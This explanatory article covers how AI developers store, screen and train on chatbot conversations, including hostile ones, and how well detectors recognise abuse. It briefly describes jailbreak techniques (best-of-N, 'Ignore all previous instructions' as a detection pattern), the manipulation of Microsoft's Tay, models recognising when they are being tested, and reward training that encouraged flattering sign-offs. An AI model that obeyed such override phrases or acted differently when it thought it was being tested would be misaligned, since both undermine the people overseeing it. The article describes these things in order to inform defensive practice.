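# How AI developers screen hostile and low-quality user conversations before keeping them or training on them

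## What happens to a conversation between the chat window and a training set?

AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Meta AI run on language models. A language model is a large set of numbers (parameters) that a developer adjusts, over millions of examples, until the model predicts text well. Some of those examples come from the chatbots' users. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists three sources of training material: public internet content, data from partner companies, and information that users, human trainers and researchers provide.

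A conversation log is the stored record of what a user and a chatbot wrote to each other, with any ratings and account data. Developers who train on logs usually use fine-tuning, which means training a model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Choosing that set is difficult because useful requests are mixed with insults, threats, careless ratings and private details, often in the same log. Companies publish terms and privacy pages on what they may do with conversations, but very little on how their filters treat a user who swears. Most of the detail comes from research papers, many of them based on public collections of logs.

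### Why developers want real conversations

Real conversations show developers what people ask for and where the answers fail. OpenAI says in *How your data is used to improve model performance* that it trains ChatGPT further on people's conversations, unless they opt out, because models improve through exposure to real-world problems. Anthropic says in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) that it wants to use conversations to make later models better at coding, analysis and reasoning, and to make its detectors of harmful content flag fewer harmless conversations.

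The alternative is to pay people to write and rate conversations. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a report on a chatbot that Meta opened to adults in the United States, argues that paid work does not scale far enough. Paid work also drifts from what users want, because workers write largely about what the researchers' instructions specify. The report also notes that when a chatbot is open to the public, ordinary users may not care enough to give good feedback, and some are hostile.

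To measure how much feedback ordinary conversations contain, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used GPT-4o to classify user messages from WildChat, a public collection of more than one million conversations with ChatGPT. In 26.51% of the messages, the user tried again and added a clarification, correction or complaint. Only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction. After the fifth turn, retries with feedback made up 83.15% of user messages. The labels are one model's judgement, and the retry category includes calm refinements as well as anger. Even so, users evidently tell a chatbot far more about what is missing from its answers than about what they liked.

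The real requests in WildChat were also more varied than those in two standard sets of annotated feedback. On a measure of how far apart requests are in meaning, WildChat scored 0.865, HelpSteer2 0.848 and HH-RLHF 0.751.

### What a conversation can train

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) divides a conversation log into pieces, each made up of everything written so far (x), the chatbot's next answer (y), and the user's next message (o). Because x contains all the earlier pieces, an insult first appears in o, as a reaction, and then stays in x for the rest of the conversation. Its effect on a model depends on the kind of training.

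The simplest way to train on a conversation is imitation. The developer picks one side of the conversation as the target, and training makes the model more likely to write that text. According to Shuster and colleagues, copying the human side works where both parties play similar roles, and it brought large improvements in LIGHT, a text-adventure game. It does not work for assistants, because people who give a chatbot orders do not want orders back. An assistant needs good answers as targets, and a wrong answer is a bad target even if the user responded politely. Some researchers copy the user's side on purpose. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) describes models trained on WildChat to play the user, and a model trained this way learns to write the user's insults too.

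Preference training works by comparison. A preference pair consists of two answers to one prompt, one marked as better, and Jin and colleagues built such pairs out of users' follow-ups. They took a message in which the user had tried again with feedback, prompted a model to revise the earlier answer accordingly, and marked the revision as better than the original. They then trained on the pairs with a method called Direct Preference Optimization. Leaving out a term for the user's personal tastes, training raises this quantity for each pair:

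$$\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^{+}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{+}\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^{-}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{-}\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here y⁺ is the better answer, y⁻ is the worse one, π is the model in training, and π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from the start of training. β controls how sharply the model learns the preference, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training makes the model favour the revision over the original more than it did at the start. The model learns from the correction in the user's angry message, but it does not learn to write the message itself.

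Developers can also use feedback to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how well people will like an answer, and then train the chatbot towards answers with high scores. The feedback can be pairs or simple reactions. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the heart that users of Meta AI can attach to an answer, which about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive. They collected one million examples from live traffic, raised the share with hearts to 10%, and trained a model to predict whether an answer would get one. They then trained chatbots on a mixture of three rewards, with weights of 0.7 for helpfulness, 0.3 for safety, and either 0.1 or 0.3 for predicted hearts. In a live test, the lower weight led to 9.7% more hearts than a version without that reward, and the higher weight led to 28% more. The higher weight also reduced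 helpfulness more. Training too strongly for hearts produced repetitive sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

The same paper describes what Meta did with hostile material, which large companies rarely disclose. Users seldom react well to refusals, even valid ones, so the reward model sometimes gave valid refusals lower scores. Han and colleagues tried to filter out the examples that caused this bias with a light safety classifier, but this helped only marginally. They kept the adversarial examples and relied on the separate safety reward to offset the bias. The paper documents this one experiment, not a standing policy at Meta.

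The third thing a conversation can train is a safety classifier, and developers need hostile text to train one. BlenderBot 3's developers trained a separate model to label text as safe or unsafe, using collections of toxic comments and of deliberate attempts to provoke chatbots. The model checked both the user's message and the chatbot's reply, and if either looked unsafe, the chatbot changed the subject. Similarly, Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* states that the company may use its users' conversations, when flagged for safety review, to train models for its Safeguards team, which enforces the rules of use.

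### One conversation, stage by stage

The steps below are a general scheme pieced together from company statements and research practice, not any one company's documented pipeline. A real system may run them in a different order or repeat some of them.

A user pastes a short program into a chatbot and asks for code that removes duplicate names from a list without changing the order. The program contains the user's work email address and a database password. The chatbot's code removes the duplicates but scrambles the order. The user clicks thumbs-down and writes, with some swearing, that the chatbot is useless and that it had to keep the order.

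The log goes into storage. Retention means keeping a log for some period, whether or not anyone trains a model on it. If the user deletes the chat, the log may go no further. Anthropic promises not to use deleted conversations for future training, but deleting a chat does not reverse the changes that a finished training run has already made to the model's parameters.

The developer next checks whether it has permission to train on the conversation. OpenAI trains on individual users' conversations unless they opt out and excludes business customers' data by default, while Anthropic asks individual users to choose. Without permission, the developer keeps the log for a time but does not train the general model on it. However, Anthropic lists feedback submitted through its buttons as a separate ground for using material, so a user who clicks thumbs-down in annoyance may make a conversation available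 for training despite having declined.

A moderation classifier, a model that scores text against a fixed list of harmful categories such as harassment or violence, also checks the log and may flag it as a possible breach of the usage rules. Swearing at a chatbot may or may not trigger a flag, since it differs from both pressing the chatbot to drop its rules and asking for violent text. An unflagged log moves on to the next step, while a flagged one may be used for safety work, and the developer may also exclude it from training the general model. Anthropic treats a flag as sufficient grounds for using a conversation, so a flagged conversation could help train a misuse detector even if the user had opted out of general training. OpenAI says it filters hate speech and adult content out of public web text before training, but it is unclear whether it filters chat logs the same way.

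Precision and recall measure the two kinds of mistake that every such screen makes. If 20 of 1,000 logs contain real threats and a screen flags 25 logs, including 15 of those 20, it wrongly flags 10 harmless logs and misses 5 that contain threats. Its precision, the share of flagged items that belong to the category, is 15 out of 25, or 60%. Its recall, the share of items in the category that it flags, is 15 out of 20, or 75%.

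The developer can lower the score at which the screen flags a log. The screen might then catch 19 of the 20 threats but flag 60 logs in all, which raises recall to 95% and lowers precision to about 32%. Whether that is an improvement depends on what happens to flagged logs. If a person reviews them, the 41 false alarms take up the reviewer's time. If the system deletes them, the developer loses 41 conversations from which a model could have learned. Rare categories are even harder to screen. If only two of the 1,000 logs contained real threats and the screen raised ten false alarms, precision could not exceed 17%.

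The developer next has to deal with personal data, which takes two steps. The first is de-linking, which separates the conversation from the account that produced it. Anthropic de-links chats automatically before using them, and OpenAI (2025) describes a similar step for ChatGPT conversations. De-linking doesn't remove the email address and password inside the pasted program, so the developer also needs a tool that finds personal details in the text and masks them. OpenAI has built one, Privacy Filter, for its training data, and Anthropic also filters or obscures sensitive data. If the masking works, the log goes to the next stage. If too much personal data remains, a cautious developer would leave the log out of the training set or delete it.

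A person, or more often a program, then grades what is left. One common tool is a language-model judge, a general language model that receives written criteria and grades or labels each conversation. The grade depends heavily on the criterion. The invented conversation fails as an example of a correct answer but does well as an example of a usable correction, because the user stated exactly what was wrong. Other filters are cruder. *Flipping the Dialogue* removed near-duplicates from 478,498 English WildChat conversations, leaving 384,336, about a fifth fewer. Jin and colleagues kept only users with enough history and meaningful feedback, and discarded any revised answer that scored below the original, to guard against harmful follow-ups. They found such filtering essential to learning from noisy conversations. In their tests, training on preferences also worked better than training the model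 to imitate the better answers.

By the last stage the log may have more than one use. The scrambled code and a corrected version can form a preference pair for the general model. The swearing can serve as a labelled example for a safety classifier, perhaps as a case it should not flag. If the log suits neither use, it stays in storage until its retention period ends. A copy in a training set may last longer than the original. OpenAI keeps information in training data for as long as it considers reasonably necessary, subject to periodic review.

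### Tay, March 2016

The danger of learning from hostile users became widely known through Tay, a Microsoft chatbot. Microsoft designed Tay to imitate a young American woman and to learn from the people who wrote to it, and released it on Twitter on 23 March 2016. It was soon posting racist and sexist messages. Ingram (2016) reported in Fortune that it had denied the Holocaust and insulted a prominent female game developer. Microsoft suspended the account within 16 hours, after more than 96,000 tweets.

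Microsoft's explanation changed over the next two days. On 24 March it first attributed the messages to Tay's learning: "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate." In an email the same day, quoted in eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, a spokesperson instead blamed a "coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills". On 25 March Peter Lee, corporate vice president of Microsoft Research, apologised in a blog post and attributed the failure to a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had "exploited a vulnerability in Tay". That put part of the fault in the product, but Microsoft did not say what the vulnerability was.

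The omission limits what anyone can learn from the case. Tay posted many of the offensive tweets because users told it to repeat after them, and it is not publicly known whether Microsoft built in that ability or Tay picked it up. A chatbot can repeat a sentence without being trained on it, so those tweets are poor evidence of how training on hostile conversations affects a model. Tay posted other tweets, including Holocaust denial, in reply to questions. Those are more likely to have resulted from learning, though Microsoft's statements do not establish whether they did.

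Shuster and colleagues later cited Tay as their example of what adversarial users can do, and they did not let BlenderBot 3 learn during conversations. They planned to retrain it in large successive batches, which leaves time to screen what users have written before a model learns from it.

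## Which conversations do developers keep, for how long and for what?

A developer that retrains a model in batches has to store conversations until the next batch is ready. Anthropic and OpenAI publish fairly specific rules on how long they store conversations and what they may use them for. For Google, Meta and Microsoft, the fullest comparison is a Stanford study of the policies in force in May 2025, some of which may have changed since. The study did not cover xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, and neither do the comparisons below.

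### Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules in late 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI have separate rules for consumer accounts (the free and paid plans that individuals sign up for) and for business customers, who include firms whose own software sends requests to a model through an interface called an API. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* covers consumers, and its *How long do you store my organization’s data?* covers businesses. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* gives the retention periods for ChatGPT, and a separate OpenAI help page lists the reasons staff may read chats.

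| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Training on consumer chats | Yes, unless the user opts out | Yes, unless the user opts out |
| Training on business chats | No, unless the customer gives permission | No, unless the customer opts in |
| Chat that a consumer deletes | Erased within 30 days, with exceptions for legal duties, disputes and rule-breaking | Erased within 30 days, unless already de-identified or needed for security or legal reasons |
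| Copy kept for training | Up to 5 years, de-identified | No fixed period |
| Private mode | Incognito chats: no training | Temporary chats: no training, but OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety |
| Rating an answer | Makes the whole conversation available for training, even after an opt-out; kept for 5 years | Makes the whole conversation available for training, even after an opt-out |
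| Safety flag | Text kept for up to 2 years and classification scores for up to 7; available for safety training even after an opt-out | Longer storage possible; no fixed period |
| Staff access | For business data from its strongest models: approved reviewers only, for example after a flag | For abuse and security investigations, support, legal matters and, unless the user has opted out, model improvement |

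"De-identified" means the company has removed the details that tie a chat to a person, though the tools used to do this can miss some clues.

The 30-day periods apply to deleted chats, so a saved chat can last much longer. OpenAI keeps saved and archived chats until the user deletes them. Anthropic announced in 2025 that people who declined training would stay on its "existing 30-day data retention period", but its storage page mentions the 30 days only for chats that the user deletes. A chat left in a user's history presumably stays there.

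When a user turns off the training setting, Anthropic stops using both their earlier and new chats for future training, although training runs already in progress continue. OpenAI promises users who opt out only that it will not train on their new conversations.

### Anthropic's change of August 2025

Until 2025 Anthropic did not train Claude on ordinary consumer chats unless the user had agreed. That August it announced that it would ask everyone on its consumer plans whether it could train on their chats. New users would choose when they signed up. Existing users saw a pop-up and had until 8 October to decide, after which they could not use Claude until they chose. For users who allowed training, Anthropic extended storage from 30 days to five years, but only for new chats and old ones that the user resumed. Anthropic said it needed the extra time to develop models and improve safety.

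Anthropic presented the change as giving users a choice. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, described it as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because the new policy allowed training unless the user turned it off. Both descriptions are accurate, since users are asked to choose but now have to act to refuse. Later revisions kept the wording. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, compared the policy that took effect on 8 July 2026 with the version before it, and both permit training "unless you opt out through your account settings".

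### What opting out does not cover

A rating overrides an opt-out at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and it covers the whole conversation. If a user who has opted out discusses a medical problem, then asks for a recipe in the same chat and clicks thumbs-down on the answer, the medical discussion becomes available too. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company stores the entire related conversation, including the user's style settings, for up to five years. It leaves out raw content from connected services such as Google Drive, unless the user has copied it into the chat. Anthropic does not explain on its storage page whether deleting the chat also withdraws the feedback.

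A safety flag also overrides an opt-out at Anthropic, but it is less clear which models the company may then train. Anthropic's help page on training mentions only detection, enforcement and models for the Safeguards team. The privacy policy that ConductAtlas recorded more broadly allows Anthropic to use flagged conversations for "model improvement" to detect harmful content, enforce its policies "or advance AI safety research". Anthropic's older *Model Training Notice* simply listed flagged conversations among its training data.

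A threat detector clearly fits all three descriptions. Training Claude itself to respond better to threats could count as safety research, and the privacy policy does not rule it out. Anthropic has not said whether it trains Claude this way.

OpenAI's help pages contain no matching permission to train on flagged chats from people who have opted out. Once someone opts out, staff can no longer read their chats to improve models, but may still read them to investigate abuse or a security incident.

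### Does abuse stay in storage longer than ordinary talk?

How Anthropic keeps and uses a conversation depends on the user's settings. If a user who has opted out of training swears at Claude and then deletes the chat, Anthropic erases it within 30 days unless a system flags it. If a system does flag it, Anthropic may keep the text for two years and the classification scores for seven. If the user had clicked thumbs-down before deleting the chat, Anthropic's five-year retention period for feedback data would apply.

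If a user allows training, however, Anthropic may keep an ordinary chat in its training data for up to five years, compared with up to two years for the text of a flagged chat. Training uses a de-identified copy, but to suspend an abusive account, a company has to know whose it is.

Anthropic may also keep chats for more than two years, because it says that in all cases it may keep them "as necessary to combat violations of our Usage Policy". An automated flag starts the two-year period whether or not a person confirms the breach, so a false alarm can cause a harmless conversation to be stored for longer. In the earlier example, where a screen flagged 25 logs and ten were harmless, the rule would cover all 25. Anthropic does not say whether a reviewer who finds no breach can shorten the period.

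OpenAI's rules also allow longer storage after a problem. The company's privacy policy, as ConductAtlas reproduces it, lets OpenAI keep personal data after a deletion request for "legitimate security, safety, or legal reasons". It gives no time limit, so outsiders cannot tell from it how long OpenAI would keep a threatening message.

Anthropic's periods for flagged consumer chats are not new. Anthropic's *Data input controls and audit*, an older page, already gave a maximum of two years for the text and seven years for the scores. Other periods have changed:

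| | Older page | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged consumer text | Up to 2 years | Up to 2 years |
| Flagged business text | 90 days | Up to 2 years |
| Classification scores | 7 years | Up to 7 years |
| Feedback and bug reports | 10 years | 5 years |

Business customers have seen the largest increase in retention time. Anthropic once kept their flagged text for 90 days and may now keep it for up to two years. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the two-year limit also applies to flagged chats from firms with a zero data retention agreement, under which a developer normally stores nothing once it has answered a request.

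### What developers do with flagged conversations

Flagged conversations help train the classifiers that flag them, and false alarms are as useful for this as real abuse. If a classifier keeps flagging programmers who write about "killing" a process, it needs examples of that phrase labeled "harmless", which a developer can find among the flagged conversations.

Developers also use stored conversations to investigate accounts, because a series of messages from one account can reveal a plan that a single message may not. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping that one gets through. Anthropic also mentions state-sponsored espionage and data extortion, which its classifiers may detect only by analyzing many requests together.

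For this reason Anthropic ended zero data retention for its strongest models, including Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, except where it expressly agrees otherwise. Since 9 June 2026 it has required 30 days of storage for these models. Consumer accounts were unaffected because Anthropic already stored their chats. By default no employee can read the stored business text. A small group of approved reviewers can open it through a controlled procedure, for example after it has been flagged, and each access is recorded in a log they cannot alter. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless a system has flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it.

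OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for patterns across related requests while the customer keeps control of the text. The text stays either on the customer's infrastructure or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. When the system detects a risk, OpenAI receives the category and severity of the alert but not the words that caused it. The main exception is images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI keeps for manual review because the law requires it to report them. OpenAI planned to start introducing the system in September 2026.

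Anthropic's reviewers can read a flagged exchange and see, for example, that a security researcher was doing legitimate work, but the customer has to accept that strangers may read its data. OpenAI's staff cannot read the exchange, so a customer who wants to challenge an alert has to decide whether to share the text.

### Finding misuse in groups of conversations

Some misuse is hard to see in any single conversation. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, described a system that Anthropic built to find patterns across large numbers of chats without having people read them. It works in stages:

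1. A language model answers set questions about each conversation, such as what the user wanted done, and leaves out private details.
2. The system turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together.
3. A method called k-means sorts the embeddings into groups, each gathered around a central point.
4. The system discards any group that comes from too few accounts or too few conversations.
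5. A model writes a title and summary for each remaining group, again without private details, and a further check removes any summary that still contains them.
6. The system arranges the groups into a hierarchy, from broad topics down to narrow ones, which analysts can browse and colour by features such as the share of refusals.

To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio recovered the topics with 94% accuracy, against 5% for random guessing, though artificial conversations may be tidier than real ones. In an audit of 5,000 real conversations, none of the final groups contained private information. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a developer can afford to run the system often.

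Anthropic used Clio to find and ban a network of automated accounts that was using the free version of Claude to write spam for search engines. A single request for a keyword-heavy article looks ordinary, but thousands of near-identical requests from different accounts look suspicious. The company also used Clio to watch for unexpected problems around product launches and major world events, and to check whether its other classifiers were too sensitive in some areas, often flagging groups of harmless conversations, or failed to flag groups full of harmful requests.

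Clio is less suited to finding one persistently abusive person, because the size limits in stage four would either drop that person's conversations or merge them into a larger group of similar ones. To catch an individual, developers depend on flags and account reviews.

### Building tests from real traffic

Developers also use stored conversations, whether or not they were flagged, to test new models before release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the method. OpenAI takes a recent conversation, removes the old model's last answer, and has the new model write a replacement. Automated graders then check the new answers for bad behaviour, such as lying about using a tool or producing forbidden sexual content. Because the conversations are a representative sample, the share of bad answers estimates how often the new model will misbehave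 after release.

OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. It used only conversations from users who allowed their data to improve models, and removed identifying information first. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, it recorded predictions of how often the model would show 20 kinds of bad behaviour. Across all the models it studied, the typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000 messages, for example, the prediction might have been 15 or about 7. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger.

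Real conversations also make it harder for a model to detect that it is being tested. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real traffic and 5.1% of simulated traffic as tests, but identified traditional tests almost every time. A representative sample would include insults and threats about as often as users send them, unless OpenAI filters them out, which it does not mention in its account. The method cannot measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than about one in 200,000 messages, so it could miss a rare but dangerous response to a threat. OpenAI still uses deliberately difficult prompts to look for such cases.

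OpenAI also tried the method with 100,000 public WildChat conversations. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. This makes public logs a usable but weaker substitute for a company's own traffic. Outside researchers who study hostile users usually have access only to public logs.

### The Stanford study of six developers

*User Privacy and Large Language Models*, a Stanford study by King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), is the broadest comparison of company rules. It compares Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group on AI safety. By some estimates, the six companies have nearly 90% of the American chatbot market.

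The researchers collected 28 documents by reading each company's main privacy policy, following its links, and opening accounts with the chatbots to find notices that appear only in the product. They marked passages by hand instead of using language models, which might have introduced errors, and a second researcher checked each person's work. Their categories came mainly from the California Consumer Privacy Act, a state law that requires companies to disclose how they handle personal data.

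King and colleagues concluded that all six companies appeared to train on consumer chats by default, while business data was typically exempt. Four of the six appeared to include chats from children under 18. Important details were often missing from the main policy and appeared only in help pages and other documents. OpenAI's rules, for example, were spread over at least six documents. For the three large companies not covered above, the study found the following:

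| May 2025 | Google (Gemini) | Meta (Meta AI) | Microsoft (Copilot) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on consumer chats | By default | By default | By default |
| Opting out | Possible, but the study disagrees with itself on how clearly | No clear route | Possible |
| Storage | 18 months by default; users can choose 3 or 36 | As long as Meta considers necessary | Not indefinite |
| Ratings and other feedback used for training | Yes | Not specified | Not specified |
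| Human review | Yes; reviewed chats kept for 3 years, apart from the account | Contract workers, according to press interviews | Not reported |

Google keeps chats longer once humans have reviewed them, much as Anthropic does with chats flagged for safety. Intelligibberish's *AI Privacy Audit February 2026* (2026), a secondary guide for users, reported that Google could keep reviewed Gemini chats for up to three years even if users deleted their activity. It also reported that Google kept chats for up to 72 hours when users had turned activity storage off, partly to detect abuse. Contract workers at Meta told reporters that they routinely saw information identifying the people whose chats they reviewed, and the reporters identified at least one user themselves.

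More recent changes have both expanded and limited how developers use what people share. Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* reported that Google would train on photos and other material that people upload through its search engine unless they opt out. Meta had begun introducing an Incognito Chat mode that stores no data, but it still used ordinary conversations with Meta AI to personalise content and advertising.

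The study has some weaknesses. Its main finding covers all six companies, but Amazon's policies did not mention AI training. The researchers relied instead on a notice in Amazon's chatbot interface, and their comparison table marks the company as "Not Specified". They found no clear way to opt out at Google, but their table lists one. They also conclude in the text that every developer keeps some chats indefinitely, mainly for safety investigations or quality checks, but the table lists indefinite storage only at Amazon, Meta and OpenAI. The text and table may refer to different things, since a company can delete most chats on schedule and still keep a few indefinitely. The researchers compared written policies and had no access to the companies' systems to check what the companies actually do.

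### Rude conversations that break no rule

Anthropic and OpenAI do not say in these documents how they treat rude but permitted conversations when training their general models. King and colleagues report no such statement from Amazon, Google, Meta or Microsoft, but they were studying privacy and did not look for one. The closest thing to a disclosure is the experiment by Han and colleagues at Meta, who kept adversarial examples in one reward model's training data.

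Under the published rules, rudeness by itself makes no difference. Anthropic and OpenAI may train on a rude conversation if the user has not opted out and no system flags it. They may also discard it later because a classifier or language-model judge gives it a low grade, but the companies do not explain in these documents how those tools grade swearing. They also do not explain how hostile a message to the chatbot must be to trigger a flag, so a user cannot tell in advance how long an insult will be stored.

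## How common is hostility towards chatbots, and can software recognise it?

Since 12 November 2026, Anthropic's usage policy has banned "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models. According to Goa (2026), in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won't Say What It Protects*, Anthropic intends the rule for users who are repeatedly cruel for no discernible purpose. Ordinary frustration, pushback, dark fiction and testing remain allowed. To apply such a rule automatically, software would have to work out whom a user is attacking, whether the attacks continue, and why. The evidence below suggests that common tools struggle even with the first.

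### Three meanings of "abusive"

People use the phrase "abusive conversation" for three things. Directed hostility means insults, threats or abuse aimed at the chatbot, such as telling it that it is useless. Coercive misuse means pressure meant to make the chatbot break its rules, with or without rude language. Its best-known form is the jailbreak, a prompt that tells the chatbot to ignore its instructions or to act as a model without restrictions. Falsely claiming to be a doctor or a police officer is another form. A harmful-content request asks for hateful, sexual or violent text, and it may be polite.

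A conversation can contain all three or only one. A user can insult a chatbot while asking for help with ordinary code, a situation that *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse* (2026) tests. Another can politely ask for a racist joke.

A developer would want to handle logs of insults, jailbreaks and requests for harmful content differently, but a filter with a single "abusive" label would treat them all alike. An insult may come with a usable correction, and a jailbreak can help train a misuse detector. For a harmful-content request, the most important fact is whether the chatbot complied.

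### Counting people and counting messages

About a third of American chatbot users have sworn at or insulted a chatbot, according to a study by the company Searchable, reported in Cawley's *Don't get irrit-AI-ted* (2026). The study covered 8 million messages to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude from September 2025 to September 2026, according to *Величезна кількість людей ображає ШІ*, a news report by the Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал.

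The headline figure is a share of people, so someone who swore once counts as much as someone who swears every day. If 100 people each send 100 messages and 33 of those people swear in one message each, 33% of users have sworn, but only 0.33% of messages contain swearing. A developer filtering messages needs to know the share of messages.

*近三分之一美國用戶罵 AI 機器人 Anthropic 新規遏止惡意行為* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese report on the same study, attributes 52% of hostile messages to ignored instructions, wrong or invented answers, and misunderstood requests, and another 8% to refusals and lectures. Chatbots solved the user's problem 24% of the time when the user was insulting and 35% otherwise. People are more likely to swear when a chatbot is already failing, so this doesn't show that insults make answers worse.

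Researchers were measuring how often users abused chatbots before chatbots ran on large language models. Cercas Curry and Rieser (2019), in *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents*, searched 600,000 conversations for abusive keywords and found abuse in about 5% of the collection. They cited earlier reports of 11% and 30%.

For *ConvAbuse* (2021), Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Rieser had people label 6,837 messages to three older systems: a social chatbot built for Amazon's Alexa, a bot that sold carbon offsets, and a version of ELIZA, a rule-based imitation of a psychotherapist. About 20% of the labels were "abusive", but the researchers had searched for offensive keywords when choosing messages from two of the systems. They had every message to the carbon-offset bot labelled, and 6.7% of those labels were "abusive".

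In that collection, 92% of the abuse targeted the system itself. The older bots could not write a story or joke on request, so a user who typed something offensive was usually talking to the bot or about it. Users can ask a modern chatbot for almost any text, so their offensive messages are often requests for writing.

### The audit of 777,453 conversations

*How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (Zeng, Hasan and He, 2026) gives the most detailed count of hostility towards language-model chatbots. It uses LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of one million conversations with 25 models.

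*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) draws on conversations from about 210,000 internet addresses between April and August 2023. Zheng and colleagues collected them through their free website, where people could chat with one model or compare two side by side without registering. Most users were hobbyists and researchers who wanted to test the latest models, and the team deliberately left in low-quality, repeated and unsafe conversations. The rates below therefore describe people probing the models of 2023, and ordinary use in 2026 may look very different.

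Zeng and colleagues ran two detectors over the 777,453 English conversations, which contain 1,498,473 user messages. The first is a list of word patterns in eight categories. One insult pattern, for example, matches "you are", an optional word such as "so" or "really", and then a word from a list that includes "stupid" and "useless". In messages of more than 800 characters, a match counts only near the beginning or the end, because long messages often contain pasted books or code. Jailbreak patterns are exempt from this limit.

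Zeng and colleagues used a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, to judge how many matches were genuine. It read up to 80 matches per category, one message at a time and without the rest of the conversation. A match counted as genuine only if the user was speaking in their own voice and addressing the chatbot. Quotations, fiction, code and translation tasks did not count.

| Category | Example of a match | Share of user messages matched | Share of checked matches that were genuine |
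|---|---|---|---|
| Profanity | A swear word | 0.79% | 11.5% |
| Demands | "Just answer the question" | 0.45% | 16.5% |
| Sexual pressure | A demand for explicit role-play | 0.45% | 73.1% |
| Jailbreaks | "Ignore all previous instructions" | 0.43% | 82.4% |
| Insults | "You are so useless" | 0.086% | 30.0% |
| Threats | "I will delete you" | 0.023% | 49.3% |
| Identity hate | An attack on a religious or ethnic group | 0.010% | 1.3% |
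| False authority | A claim to work for OpenAI | 0.002% | 39.1% |

Word patterns work well for jailbreaks, which tend to reuse the same phrases, and badly for swearing, which turns up in stories, quotations and friendly talk. The demand patterns also matched ordinary questions that ended with "yes or no?".

Developers still have a reason to use word patterns, because checking for them takes very little computing power. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally leaked part of the code of Claude Code, its programming assistant. Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear* reported that the code appears to search users' prompts for profanity, insults and phrases such as "this sucks", and to record that the user was negative. Alex Kim, an independent developer who analysed the leak, described the signal as a measure of whether users are getting more or less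 frustrated from one release to the next. A roughly constant error rate would still leave that trend visible, but false alarms matter much more if a developer uses the same signal to decide which conversations to delete.

The second detector was OpenAI's moderation API, which Zheng and colleagues had already run on every message. Zeng and colleagues grouped its four labels for harassment and hate, which together covered 1.10% of user messages. In their own instructions for a moderation model, Zheng and colleagues defined harassment as harassing language "towards any target". Under such a definition, an insult to the chatbot and a request for an insulting joke about someone else can receive the same label.

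### Two detectors that barely agree

Of the 31,755 messages that matched a word pattern, only 3,240 also had a harassment flag. Zeng and colleagues measured the agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}=\frac{0.9721-0.9683}{1-0.9683}\approx 0.12$$

Here p_o is the share of messages on which the detectors gave the same verdict, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if their flags were unrelated. The detectors agreed on 97.2% of messages, but two unrelated detectors with the same flag rates would have agreed on 96.8%, because most messages are harmless and neither detector flags them. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

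The figure could be low even if both detectors work well, because a jailbreak may contain no toxic language for a moderation classifier to find, and a politely worded request for hateful text may match no insult pattern. The judge read 223 messages that had a harassment flag but matched no word pattern. Only 8.1% were attacks on the chatbot. Many of the rest were requests for toxic text, often made using a template with instructions to write something offensive in the voice of a particular group.

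Among messages that both detectors had flagged, 35.0% attacked the chatbot. Much of the remainder was erotica and role-play full of swearing.

### What a filter built on harassment flags would catch

Suppose a developer wants to find messages that mistreat the chatbot and deletes every message with a harassment flag. The audit's figures make it possible to estimate the result:

| Messages flagged by | Number | Genuine share | Estimated genuine cases |
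|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 3,240 | 35.0% | 1,130 |
| Harassment flag only | 13,244 | 8.1% | 1,070 |
| Word patterns only | 28,515 | 39.5% | 11,260 |
| Total | 44,999 | 30% | 13,470 |

The filter would delete 16,484 messages, of which about 2,200 attack the chatbot, giving a precision of about 13%. It would miss the roughly 11,260 cases that only the word patterns caught, so its recall would be about 16% of all known cases.

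If the developer deleted only the messages that both detectors flagged, precision would rise to 35%, but recall would fall to about 8%. Deleting every message that either detector flagged would catch all the known cases, but would also remove about 31,500 wrongly flagged messages.

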